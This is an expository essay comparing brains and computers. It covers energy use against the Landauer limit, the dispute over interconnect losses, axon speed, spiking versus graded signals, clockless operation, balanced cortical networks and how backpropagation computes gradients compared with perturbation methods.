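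Direct estimates put the brain's energy use far above the Landauer limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, notes compiled by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jess Riedel accepts that 20 watts would allow at most about $10^{22}$ erasures a second, but thinks it very unlikely that the brain comes close to this. Even a simple signal to kick a leg uses far more energy than its few bits require. *Brain activity and cognition* cites about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit for vision in blowflies. One ATP molecule releases more than ten times the Landauer limit, so the fly uses at least 100,000 times the limit. Levy and Calvert's factor for human neurons is higher still, at $10^8$.

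Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach the opposite conclusion, putting the brain at only 1.26 times the limit. Their result depends on their estimate of how much computing the brain does. They simulated small groups of neurons, treated the long repeating patterns of activity as stored information, and scaled up to $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second, which by their count matches about 78,000 modern graphics chips. Nobody has measured the brain doing arithmetic at anything like that rate, and if it does only a thousandth as much, the figure rises to 1,260 times the limit.

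### The dispute over wires

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, also doubts that the brain's wires are about as efficient as wires can be. They could be that efficient even if the brain as a whole were far from the Landauer limit. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts is enough to send a bit reliably down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because they are much easier to build that way. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chip wires lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

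Byrnes lists several ways around this, such as a microscopic voltage converter at each transistor, but does not expect any of them in commercial chips soon. He considers it a coincidence that Cannell's formula is about right for present chips. Cannell answered that he regretted the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off, in which a wire can use less energy per bit if it is bigger or slower. He still thinks it significant that axons and copper wires, with such different origins, use similar amounts of energy to send a bit a given distance.

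Another participant, spxtr, checked the bound against a real cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the outcome of a contest to check Cannell's claims, reproduces the calculation. One watt of signal enters 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable and 94 milliwatts come out. At that signal strength the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so each bit loses about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lowest figure of 10 femtojoules. The example shows that the bound is not universal, but the cable is far too thick for a chip or a skull, so it does not show that a brain could have had better wires. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical", though he still thought many of the design trade-offs were sensible.

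If Byrnes is right, $E$ could in principle be a million times smaller, and a 10-watt machine could then read the same memory a million times as often. Cannell's argument is a good explanation of why a 10-watt machine with present-day wires would have to be slow or small, but it doesn't show that every possible 10-watt machine would have to be.

Cooling is a weaker constraint than Cannell suggests. He calculates that a brain that lost heat only by radiation would get hot enough to boil its blood, and that one a tenth as wide would reach about 900 °C (1,180 kelvin). But blood carries heat out of the brain, as fans and liquids do for chips. By his own estimate, a brain running a thousand times faster would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a graphics chip, which engineers already know how to cool.

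### Slow materials

Neurons would be slow even with an unlimited energy supply. A spike depends on ion channels, which are proteins that open and close by changing shape, and a larger supply does not make them change shape faster.

Nor does an axon carry current from one end to the other as a copper wire does. Current enters through open channels, flows a short way through the salty fluid inside, and must charge the next patch of membrane before the channels there open in turn. *Axonal Computations* treats the membrane as a leaky capacitor, as the integrate-and-fire model does, and adds the fluid as a resistor. *New wave-type mechanism of saltatory conduction in myelinated axons* gives the standard formula for how fast a signal spreads along such a cable:

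$$v = \frac{\sqrt{G}}{C\sqrt{R}}$$

- $G$ is how easily current crosses the membrane.
- $C$ is how much charge the membrane stores.
- $R$ is the resistance of the fluid inside.

Per unit of length, an axon twice as thick has double the $G$ and $C$, because it has twice as much membrane, and a quarter of the $R$, because its cross-section is four times larger. The speed therefore rises only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. To double its speed, a bare axon must be four times as thick and take up 16 times the volume. The formula leaves out the channels that renew the spike, but *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* finds roughly the same square-root rule in a model that includes them.

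$R$ is large because the fluid in an axon is salt water, with a resistivity of about 100 ohm-centimetres, some 60 million times that of copper. The current only has to travel a short distance before the membrane renews the signal, so the energy wasted does not increase by the same ratio, but the repeated renewals take time.

Myelin reduces this problem by lowering the membrane's capacitance and leakage, so the current reaches further and charges the membrane sooner. Even so, signals in a computer's wires travel at about half the speed of light, a million times faster than in the fastest axon.

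Most of the brain's axons are thin, which saves space and energy. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* gives a median diameter of only 0.6 to 1 micrometre in the white matter of the human cortex. The thinnest axons couldn't be much thinner. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that ion channels sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon a single one could set off a false spike. These constraints arise because an animal has to grow its wiring out of fats, proteins and salt water and repair it while using it, not because of the Landauer limit.

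### Birds, aircraft and data centres

Even a brain that used its energy as well as possible would be a poor guide for machines with plenty of it, because what counts as efficient depends on what is scarce. A bar-tailed godwit can fly some 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand on its own body fat in a little over a week. An airliner covers the same distance in about half a day and burns tens of tonnes of fuel. The bird can carry only so much fat, whereas an airline can buy more kerosene and its passengers are short of time.

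Electricity is much less scarce for a data centre than food is for an animal. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* lists the brain's power use as about 12 watts and that of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, as 21 million. A machine that needed a thousand times the more usual estimate of 20 watts for the brain would use about $2 of electricity an hour, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

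Memory, on the other hand, has become expensive. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, the price of DDR5, a standard kind of computer memory, rose fivefold between September 2025 and August 2026. When memory is expensive and power is cheap, buying less memory and reading it more often makes sense, the reverse of what suits a brain.

Energy still matters at this scale because a large computer moves so much data. In *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, a conventional server uses 3,010 picojoules on a task, 3,000 of them to move data, while memory chips that do the computing themselves use 170. Putting memory and computation in the same place, as synapses and neuromorphic chips do, can therefore save energy without making a machine slow.

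### Switching speed and the speed of thought

If a chip with a billion ticks a second needed 1,000 consecutive ticks to do the work of one spike, it could still complete the same chain of steps 10,000 times faster than neurons that fire 100 times a second. The number of synapses does not affect this result if there are enough circuits to handle them all in parallel, because only steps that depend on earlier steps lengthen the chain.

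Electronics keep their speed advantage over long distances. Cannell points out that the fastest axons carry a signal about 10 centimetres in the millisecond that a spike lasts, and that wires carry one about as far in a single clock tick. A signal would take nearly 700 ticks to cross a data centre 100 metres wide, which is still less than a thousandth of a spike's duration.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Cannell calculates that reading $10^{15}$ bits, about what the brain's synapses hold, from memory 3 centimetres away would take 3 kilojoules. The figure of 350,000 femtojoules per 64 bits gives 5.5 kilojoules, so his estimate is realistic for present hardware. Reading everything 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, and reading it 10,000 times faster than that would take 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

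Running many copies at once is much more efficient, because the machine can use each weight for all of them every time it reads it. Cannell estimates that just holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021, which could then run 1,000 copies in parallel. That multiplies the amount of thinking done in an hour without making any one copy think faster.

A machine need not read all its weights at each step, though. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word). A machine may also need more or fewer sequential steps than a brain to solve a problem. Needing ten times as many would cut its speed by a factor of ten, and needing fewer would raise it. Cannell accepts that machines could think much faster than people, but he doubts that any design on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an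 artificial brain with the same clock rate, because he believes the brain already solves problems in very few steps. Whether he is right depends on which algorithms thinking requires, and clock rates and energy limits don't determine that.

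## Why neurons send spikes and run without a clock

Salt water and thin membranes make neurons slow, but they do not explain why neurons send spikes. A neuron's inputs produce a graded voltage, which can take any value within a range. Some neurons transmit that graded signal directly, but most convert it into spikes, even though this loses information and uses more energy.

### How a graded signal fades

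If no channels renew a signal in an axon, it leaks away through the membrane, and a steady voltage $V_0$ falls over a distance $x$ to

$$V(x) = V_0\,e^{-x/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{GR}},$$

where $G$ and $R$ are again the membrane's conductance and the fluid's resistance, per unit of length. The distance $\lambda$, over which the voltage falls to 37%, is around a millimetre in a thin axon. A 20-millivolt signal would shrink to 7.4 millivolts after 1 millimetre, to 0.13 after 5, and to less than a thousandth of a millivolt after 10. Fast changes fade even sooner, because the membrane takes time to charge.

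An amplifier partway along would not solve the problem, since it would amplify the noise too, and neurons have plenty of noise. Laughlin, in *Energy and the Designs of Brains*, traces this noise to the ion channels, whose high resistance makes a neuron's electrical signals small and noisy.

Suppose a signal is either 0 or 100 millivolts and passes through 100 stages, each of which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 millivolts. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of stages, so at the end its standard deviation is 100 millivolts. A receiver guessing the original value would be wrong 31% of the time. If each stage instead compares its input with a threshold of 50 millivolts and sends on a fresh 0 or 100, it makes a mistake only when its noise exceeds five standard deviations. The chance of an error over all 100 stages is then about 3 in 100,000.

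Engineers call this restoration, and an axon does much the same when each patch of membrane renews the spike at full size.

Restoration only works for signals with a limited set of values, and anything between those values is lost. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, asked when this is worthwhile. An analog circuit, which computes with continuous quantities, can add two numbers by joining two wires, because their currents sum. A typical digital circuit needs 224 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers, according to Sarpeshkar's later patent, *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*. But going from 8 bits to 16 only doubles the power or area that a digital adder needs. An analog adder needs about 65,000 times more, because its noise has to be 256 times smaller and the power or area grows with the square of that reduction.

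Analog circuits are therefore more efficient at low precision and digital ones at high precision. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design combines them, spreading analog computation over many wires of modest precision and restoring the signals at intervals. He proposed that the brain works this way, and that this is an important reason it needs only 12 watts.

Neurons partly resemble this design. Aimone and Misra describe dendrites as analog and axons as silent except for discrete spikes that rise well above the noise. Spikes have a fixed size, but their timing differs from that of the digits in a computer. As Brette points out in *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*, digits arrive in a regular sequence, whereas spikes arrive at irregular moments in continuous time.

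### Neurons that do without spikes

If neurons use spikes mainly to carry signals over long distances, those that signal only over short distances should be able to do without them. The retina fits this prediction well. Its light-sensing cells and the bipolar cells they feed send graded signals over a fraction of a millimetre. The ganglion cells, whose axons run several centimetres through the optic nerve to the brain, use spikes.

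Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2014), in *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, calculated how much information a neuron loses by converting graded voltages to spikes. They simulated a small patch of membrane with the channels that produce spikes, then removed the sodium channels so that it could produce only graded voltages. They fed both versions the same randomly varying currents. At best, the graded version transmitted 2,240 bits a second and the spiking version 235.

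Some of the information is lost before the neuron sends anything. After the spikes were removed from the simulated recording, the remaining voltage carried at most 1,094 bits a second, about half as much as the graded version. The sodium channels add noise and distort the voltage near the threshold, and each spike hides about 6 milliseconds of incoming signal.

The graded version was also more than 100 times as energy-efficient. That figure is too high for most neurons because the model used channels from the squid's giant axon, whose spikes waste an unusual amount of energy. Sengupta and colleagues still expect a substantial gap with other channels.

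Noisy input affected the spiking version less. When the signal was only twice as strong as the noise, the spiking version lost about 40% of its information and the graded version lost up to 73%, but the graded version still transmitted about four times as much. The simulated patch has no length, so it could not show the main benefit of spikes, which is that they can travel long distances without fading. Spikes are a good way to send signals down long, leaky axons, but they are not a better way to represent a signal where it arises.

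### Rate, timing and population codes

Neuroscientists describe what a neuron's identical pulses convey in terms of three kinds of code, which a brain can combine:

- In a rate code, the message is the number of spikes in some window of time, and their exact times do not matter.
- In a timing code, the times carry information that the count leaves out, such as how soon after a flash the first spike comes.
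- In a population code, the message lies in the joint activity of many neurons, whether in their spike counts, their timing or both.

A rate code in a single cortical neuron would be slow. A cell firing 5 times a second sends one spike every 200 milliseconds on average, so in a tenth of a second a receiver would usually get one spike or none, too few to distinguish this rate from 10 a second. From 100 such cells firing independently, it would get about 50 spikes in the same time at the lower rate and 100 at the higher, with a random variation of 7 to 10 spikes, so the two rates would be easy to distinguish.

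Some reactions are so fast that each stage of neurons has only about 10 milliseconds to respond, enough for about one spike per cell. This rules out counting one cell's spikes over time, but using precise spike timing or counting spikes across many cells would be fast enough.

More direct evidence that timing matters comes from studies of how much information spikes carry. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (Panzeri, Janotte et al., 2022) reviews many studies in which averaging a neuron's activity over time lost considerable information about the stimulus. It also cites evidence that the timing of individual spikes affects behaviour, which is important because an experimenter may find information that the brain never uses. Which neuron fired also matters, since an observer who mixes up the cells loses much of the information.

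Population codes have a weakness. If the random variation in different cells is correlated, averaging does not remove it. When every pair of cells has a correlation of $c$, averaging $N$ cells is only as good as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)c}$$

independent ones. With $c = 0.1$, 100 cells are worth about 9, and no number of cells is worth more than 10. Panzeri and colleagues report that in most recordings, neurons that respond to similar things do have positively correlated noise, which limits what the population can convey. Differences between neurons reduce the harm. A brain that relies on averaging therefore benefits from keeping its neurons' random variations independent.

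### Running without a clock

"Asynchronous" has two meanings in this field. It can refer to clockless operation, in which no shared signal determines when the parts of a system update, or to the asynchronous irregular state, in which neurons fire at irregular times, nearly uncorrelated with one another. Neurons without a shared clock can still fire in unison, as many do in an epileptic seizure, and a clocked computer can simulate neurons that fire irregularly.

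A clock signal would be hard to distribute across a brain. Neural signals travel at speeds that differ more than a hundredfold, so a tick sent from one place would reach some cells long after others. If every update had to wait for a signal to travel 10 centimetres at 1 metre a second, the brain could update only 10 times a second, even though cells a third of a millimetre apart can exchange signals in about a millisecond. Large computers have a similar problem, which is why each chip in a data centre runs on its own clock and coordinates with the others by sending messages.

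A neural clock would also use a lot of energy. Making a resting cell fire would take at least about 20 synapses from clock neurons. If each clock neuron made 17,500 synapses, it would take some 22 million of them to supply all 19 billion cells in the cortex. Firing 100 times a second, these clock neurons would use nearly three quarters of the energy the cortex has available for spikes, based on Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike. A signal too weak to make a resting cell fire on its own would use less.

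A circuit without a clock can stay idle until a signal arrives. *Investigation of Energy-Efficient Hybrid Analog/Digital Approximate Computation in Continuous Time* describes two chips that combine analog and clockless digital circuits, and notes that clockless digital signals let power use follow activity, unlike conventional clocked signals. Neuromorphic chips use the same principle. If a neuron that fires once every six seconds ran on a clock with 100 ticks a second, about 600 ticks would pass for each spike. Staying silent saves only the energy used for signalling, though, because a silent neuron still uses energy to maintain its resting voltage.

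In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist, suggests that spikes are also a natural way to build a device that operates in real time, which most artificial networks do not do. An animal has to respond whenever something happens, and a spike can set off the next step as soon as it arrives.

A unit that works only when a signal arrives saves energy whatever it is made of, so engineers can copy this advantage. Distributing a clock is difficult mostly because of slow wiring. A signal can cross a single chip in a few clock cycles, so a clock is practical there and makes the circuits much easier to design.

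### Dendrites that hold an input

A clocked chip stores its inputs until they have all arrived and then computes. A neuron has no clock, and an input's effect on its membrane voltage fades within tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive far apart cannot add up to a spike.

Dendrites may provide the missing storage. In the cortex, a strong enough input can make a branch produce a plateau potential, a local electrical event that keeps the voltage high for many tens of milliseconds. In a detailed simulation of a rat neuron, plateaus that started 50 milliseconds apart on three branches still added up to trigger a spike at the cell body.

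A simpler model treats each branch as a switch that stays on for a fixed time once its voltage crosses a threshold. The modellers trained an ordinary network of on-off units to sort points into three classes, then gave its weights to a network of spiking neurons with such branches. When they scattered the arrival times of the input spikes, accuracy did not fall over the range tested, whereas without these plateaus it fell quickly as the scatter grew.

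Averaging over more inputs could also overcome the scatter, but even 10 milliseconds of scatter would require hundreds of inputs whose delays varied independently. Plateaus also use a lot of energy because their currents last a long time. The model leaves out inhibition that varies over time, which can cut a plateau short. If the model is right, slow dendrites help compensate for the lack of a clock, an effect a chip gets with a few memory cells.

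### When updating one at a time helps

Updating all of a network's units at once sometimes gives a worse answer. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as stable patterns. Each unit is either +1 or −1. To update a unit, the network multiplies each of the other units' states by the connecting weight, adds the results, and sets the unit to the sign of the total.

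Take two units joined by weights of 1 in both directions, so that each copies the other. They start at (+1, −1).

- If both update at once, each copies the other's old state, and the network moves to (−1, +1). The next update returns it to (+1, −1), and it alternates forever.
- If the first unit updates alone, it copies the second, and the network moves to (−1, −1). Both units now agree, and nothing changes again.

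Hopfield defined an energy for such networks, which for two units is

$$E = -w\,s_1 s_2,$$

where $w$ is the weight and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states. The energy starts at $-1 \times (+1) \times (-1) = +1$. Simultaneous updates leave it there, while the single update lowers it to −1.

The same holds in larger networks if the weights are equal in both directions and no unit connects to itself. When one unit changes, the energy changes by minus that unit's total input times the change in its state. The new state has the same sign as the input, so the energy never rises. It cannot fall forever, so the network settles. This argument no longer applies when two connected units change together, because each responds to the other's old state.

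This is an advantage of updating one at a time, but it does not require a clockless machine. A clocked computer can also update units in turn, although it then does less in parallel. The proof also does not apply directly to brains, where connections are rarely equal in both directions and signals take time to arrive. If two neurons both change before either has received the other's signal, they behave like the pair that updates at once. The result also depends on the order of updates. If the second unit had updated first, the network would have settled at (+1, +1).

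### Irregular firing from balanced inputs

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a steady current above threshold makes a neuron fire at regular intervals. Cortical neurons usually fire irregularly, more like the clicks of a Geiger counter. *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?* (Ahmadian and Miller, 2019) reviews the main explanation, that inhibition cancels much of a cell's excitation. The average input then leaves the voltage near or below the threshold, and the cell fires only when a random fluctuation pushes the voltage above it.

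Suppose a neuron receives $K$ excitatory inputs, each spike raises its voltage by $J$, and each input sends $n$ spikes on average within one membrane time constant. If the inputs fire randomly and independently, the mean rise in voltage and its standard deviation are about

$$\mu = JKn, \qquad \sigma = J\sqrt{Kn}.$$

With 5,000 inputs that each fire twice a second, a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a $J$ of 0.5 millivolts, $Kn$ is 100. The mean is then 50 millivolts, and the standard deviation is only 5 millivolts. Because the threshold is about 20 millivolts above rest, the neuron would fire at nearly regular intervals of about 5 milliseconds.

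If inhibition also lowers the voltage by 40 millivolts on average, through 80 spikes of the same size per time constant, the average net rise is only 10 millivolts. The excitatory and inhibitory inputs vary independently, so their variances add and the standard deviation rises to 6.7 millivolts. The threshold is now 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the neuron fires irregularly.

This may look like a delicate arrangement, but van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1996), in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity*, showed that it can arise without fine tuning. They analysed large networks in which each cell has strong connections to a small fraction of the others. When excitatory cells fire more, they also drive the inhibitory cells, which push activity back down. Each population must settle where its large inputs nearly cancel:

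$$W_{EE}\,r_E - W_{EI}\,r_I + I_E \approx 0,$$
$$W_{IE}\,r_E - W_{II}\,r_I + I_I \approx 0.$$

Here $r_E$ and $r_I$ are the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells, $I_E$ and $I_I$ are the outside inputs to them, and $W_{EI}$ is the total effect of inhibitory cells on an excitatory one (the other weights follow the same pattern). The two equations together determine both rates. If both outside inputs double, both rates double, even though a single neuron's response is far less orderly.

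Firing in these networks is chaotic. It stays irregular even when outside input is constant, and a tiny change in the starting state soon alters the whole pattern of spikes. In van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, correlations between cells vanish as the network grows.

#### A fast response from slow cells

A balanced population can respond to a change in its input in much less time than a single cell's time constant. A neuron that starts at rest has to charge its membrane to threshold, which took 30 milliseconds in an earlier example. In a balanced population, the cells are at many different voltages. If the voltages in the numerical example follow a bell curve, about 2% of cells are within 1 millivolt of threshold, and a small extra input can make them fire almost at once. The excitatory and inhibitory inputs are also large compared with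 the difference between them, so the voltages move quickly until inhibition catches up.

*A computational investigation of the relationships between single-neuron and network dynamics* (2017) notes a related benefit of irregular firing, which follows the timing of the input, whereas the timing of regular firing depends mainly on how fast the membrane charges. Recurrent networks trained to track a changing signal also develop strong inhibition and strong inputs, which are characteristic of a balanced state. This suggests balance is useful for the task.

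Inhibition can also speed up the individual cell. It opens more channels, which lowers the membrane's resistance and shortens its time constant. In *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*, Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2013) compared a simulated cell that received only excitation with one whose inhibitory and excitatory currents roughly cancelled. When the inputs varied strongly, inhibition lowered the maximum firing rate from about 50 spikes a second to 25. But each spike carried more information, so the cell transmitted information at a similar total rate while using less energy. The calculation covers only the receiving cell, not the spikes that other neurons must fire to inhibit it.

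The fast response is valuable to a brain because its neurons' membranes charge slowly. Artificial units have no membrane to charge, so this advantage is not a reason to copy the brain's design.

#### Neighbours that fire independently

Nearby neurons share many of their inputs, which should make them fire together and spoil the averaging that a population code needs. Renart and colleagues (2010), in *The Asynchronous State in Cortical Circuits*, found that a balance of excitation and inhibition can prevent this too. When shared excitation rises, inhibition rises with it. The negative correlations between the two offset the effect of the shared input, so the average correlation in spiking can be very low. Recordings from the cortex of living rodents showed average correlations near zero.

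Correlations between neurons can average close to zero even when many pairs are correlated. In the visual cortex of macaques, after correcting for a source of shared variation, researchers found positive and negative correlations at different distances, which cancelled when averaged over all pairs. Such patterns can still limit how much information a population of neurons encodes, so the near-zero average doesn't contradict the harmful correlations that Panzeri and colleagues describe.

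The cortex also seems to be less tightly balanced than the original theory assumed. Ahmadian and Miller measure balance by dividing the net input by the total excitation. This ratio is 0.2 in the numerical example and approaches zero in the theory as the number of inputs grows. They argue that most evidence points to a loose balance, with a ratio of roughly 0.1 to 1. A tightly balanced population can respond only in proportion to its input, but many responses in real sensory areas are not proportional. A looser balance should also reduce the extra speed that comes from large cancelling inputs. According to *The Spectrum of Asynchronous Dynamics in Spiking Networks*, recordings from awake rodents show several kinds of asynchronous activity, with different average voltages, and the balanced model may not explain all of them.

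It is unclear how much of the irregularity is noise. *Constructing precisely computing networks with biophysical spiking neurons* (2014) describes balanced networks in which the firing rates of individual cells fluctuate while the signal they jointly represent stays constant. Such a network might need far fewer neurons than one that averages firing rates. But in another model, chaos destroyed 0.5 bits of information per spike, which would severely limit detailed timing codes beyond the immediate response to a stimulus. If the cortex behaves like that model, irregular firing is a side effect that the brain has to average away.

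### Whether brain rhythms act as a clock

Electrodes in the cortex often pick up gamma waves, rhythmic changes in voltage at about 25 to 90 cycles a second. Some neuroscientists have proposed that gamma waves act as a clock that sets when separate groups of neurons fire, so that the brain can combine signals about the same object.

A clock has to keep time from one cycle to the next. A perfect 40-hertz rhythm peaks every 25 milliseconds, so ten cycles take exactly 250 milliseconds. If each cycle instead varies independently by 5 milliseconds, the timing error after ten cycles is about 16 milliseconds. That is more than half a cycle, so the early peaks are almost useless for predicting when the later ones will come.

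Burns, Xing and Shapley (2011) tested this in *Is Gamma-Band Activity in the Local Field Potential of V1 Cortex a "Clock" or Filtered Noise?* They recorded the combined voltage of many cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques viewing images, and tracked the frequency and timing of each burst of gamma activity. They compared the bursts with simulated clock signals buried in noise and with random noise filtered to favour the same frequencies. The bursts were statistically indistinguishable from the filtered noise.

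The result concerns one brain area, and a combined voltage could hide a small group of cells that keeps better time. It is still strong evidence against a gamma clock in the area where neuroscientists have studied gamma most. Gamma could have other uses. A brief burst could synchronize cells for a few cycles without keeping time for longer, and experiments with direct stimulation found that the cortex passes on gamma-frequency input best when that input is coherent.

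A population of neurons can have a rhythm without its cells firing regularly. In models of sparsely connected networks, the total activity can oscillate while each neuron fires irregularly, typically at a lower rate than the oscillation, so it skips many cycles. The oscillation only makes a neuron more or less likely to spike at a given moment.

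## What backpropagation computes and what it needs

Brains and artificial networks both learn mainly by changing the strengths of their connections. An error appears in the final action or answer, but the connections that caused it may lie many steps earlier. Credit assignment means working out how much each connection contributed to the error, and so how it should change. In *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of learning rules, Ororbia (2023) notes that this is hard because an early unit's effect on the answer depends on all the connections and activity after it.

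The problem is easy if every weight feeds an output unit directly, because the task specifies what each output should be. It doesn't specify values for the hidden units between the input and the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the method that engineers still use for hidden units, but they were not the first to find it. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), Grossberg credits earlier work by Amari, Werbos and Parker, and says that Werbos had the modern form in 1974.

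### Two weights and the chain rule

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input $x$, one hidden unit $h$ and one output $y$. For simplicity, let each unit output its total unchanged. With a target $t$ and a loss $E$ of half the squared error,

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2.$$

Suppose $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ and $t = 0$. The hidden unit outputs 0.5, the network outputs 1, and the loss is 0.5.

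The gradient lists how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and working back. By the chain rule, if one quantity affects a second, which affects a third, the overall rate of change is the product of the two separate rates.

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of $y - t = 1$.
2. The output changes with $w_2$ at a rate of $h = 0.5$, so the gradient for $w_2$ is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.
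3. The output changes with $h$ at a rate of $w_2 = 2$, so the loss changes with $h$ at a rate of $1 \times 2 = 2$.
4. The hidden unit's output changes with $w_1$ at a rate of $x = 1$, so the gradient for $w_1$ is $2 \times 1 = 2$.

A direct test gives the same gradient. Raising $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the output to 1.02 and the loss to 0.5202, an increase of about 0.01 × 2.

To reduce the loss, the training program multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ falls to 0.3 and $w_2$ to 1.95. The output drops to 0.585 and the loss to 0.17.

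### The equations for whole layers

In a larger network, a unit affects the loss through every unit it feeds, so its error is a sum over all those routes. Unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_j^{\ell} = \sum_i w_{ji}^{\ell}\, a_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad a_j^{\ell} = f(z_j^{\ell}),$$

where $a_i^{\ell-1}$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer before, $w_{ji}^{\ell}$ is the weight from that unit to unit $j$, and $f$ is the unit's function. A bias is just a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

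Let $\delta_j^{\ell}$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the total $z_j^{\ell}$. Backpropagation finds it for the last layer, $L$, and then for each earlier layer in turn:

$$\delta_j^{L} = (a_j^{L} - t_j)\, f'(z_j^{L}),$$

$$\delta_i^{\ell} = f'(z_i^{\ell}) \sum_j w_{ji}^{\ell+1}\, \delta_j^{\ell+1}.$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of the unit's function. The gradient for each weight is the error of the unit it feeds times the output of the unit it comes from:

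$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}^{\ell}} = \delta_j^{\ell}\, a_i^{\ell-1}.$$

Rumelhart and colleagues used backpropagation to show that hidden units could learn useful features that nobody had specified. One of their networks had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence of symmetry, so the network needed hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned the task with only two. In each hidden unit, the weights for mirrored inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero.

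Another network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who was whose aunt. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Its input had a separate unit for each person, with no information about age or nationality. Yet one hidden unit learned to distinguish English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

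Errors can shrink or grow as they pass through many layers, because each layer multiplies them by some factor. If every layer halves the error, about a millionth remains after 20 layers, and if every layer multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold. Engineers limit both effects by choosing the starting weights carefully and rescaling activity between layers.

### One backward pass for every weight

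The forward pass takes about one multiplication per weight, and the backward pass takes about two. One of these multiplies the weight by the error of the unit it feeds, to pass the error further back. The other multiplies that error by the earlier unit's output to get the weight's gradient. Both passes together therefore take about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, whatever the size of the network.

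An alternative to backpropagation is to change each weight slightly in turn, running the network again each time to see whether the loss falls. With a billion weights, a single update needs a billion extra forward passes. If each pass took a thousandth of a second, the update would take more than 11 days, compared with about three thousandths of a second for backpropagation.

Apart from rounding, the resulting gradient is exact for the examples the network has just processed. But it describes only the effects of very small changes to the weights, so repeated steps may not lead to the best possible weights. Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks rarely got stuck in a poor solution unless they had barely enough connections for the task.

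Backpropagation also works for networks that aren't simple stacks of layers, as long as every operation has a slope and the computation contains no loops. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, engineers use backpropagation and its close relatives to train networks that retain information from earlier steps, change continuously in time or settle into equilibrium.

### Learning by random perturbation

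A network can also estimate its gradient without sending anything backward. It changes all its weights by small random amounts, then keeps the change if the loss falls or makes the opposite change if the loss rises. The network needs only one number from outside, the change in the loss, which makes this method attractive as an explanation of how brains might learn.

In the two-weight example, raising both weights by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.025. Dividing by 0.01 gives an estimate of 2.5 for each weight's gradient. Raising $w_1$ by 0.01 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.015, which gives estimates of 1.5 for $w_1$ and −1.5 for $w_2$. Averaging the two trials gives 2 for $w_1$ and 0.5 for $w_2$, which is the correct gradient. But each trial alone is wrong, and the second gives the wrong sign for $w_2$ because changing $w_1$ affects the loss more.

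More weights make this worse, since the effect of each one is mixed with the effects of all the others. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much slower learning becomes. They studied a single layer of weights with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, and so $MN$ weights. The network had to copy another network's responses to random inputs. They compared three methods:

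- Direct gradient descent uses the exact gradient for each example, as backpropagation does.
- Node perturbation adds random noise to the $M$ outputs, and adjusts the weights to move the outputs in whichever direction lowered the error.
- Weight perturbation adds random noise to all $MN$ weights.

In weight perturbation, the noise in each update is typically $\sqrt{MN}$ times as large as the signal. Averaging over $k$ trials reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes about $MN$ trials to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The table gives the approximate number of examples each method needs to cut the removable part of the error to 37% of its initial value, when each learns at its best rate.

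| Method | Examples needed | With 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient descent | $N$ | 20 |
| Node perturbation | $MN$ | 500 |
| Weight perturbation | $MN^2$ | 10,000 |

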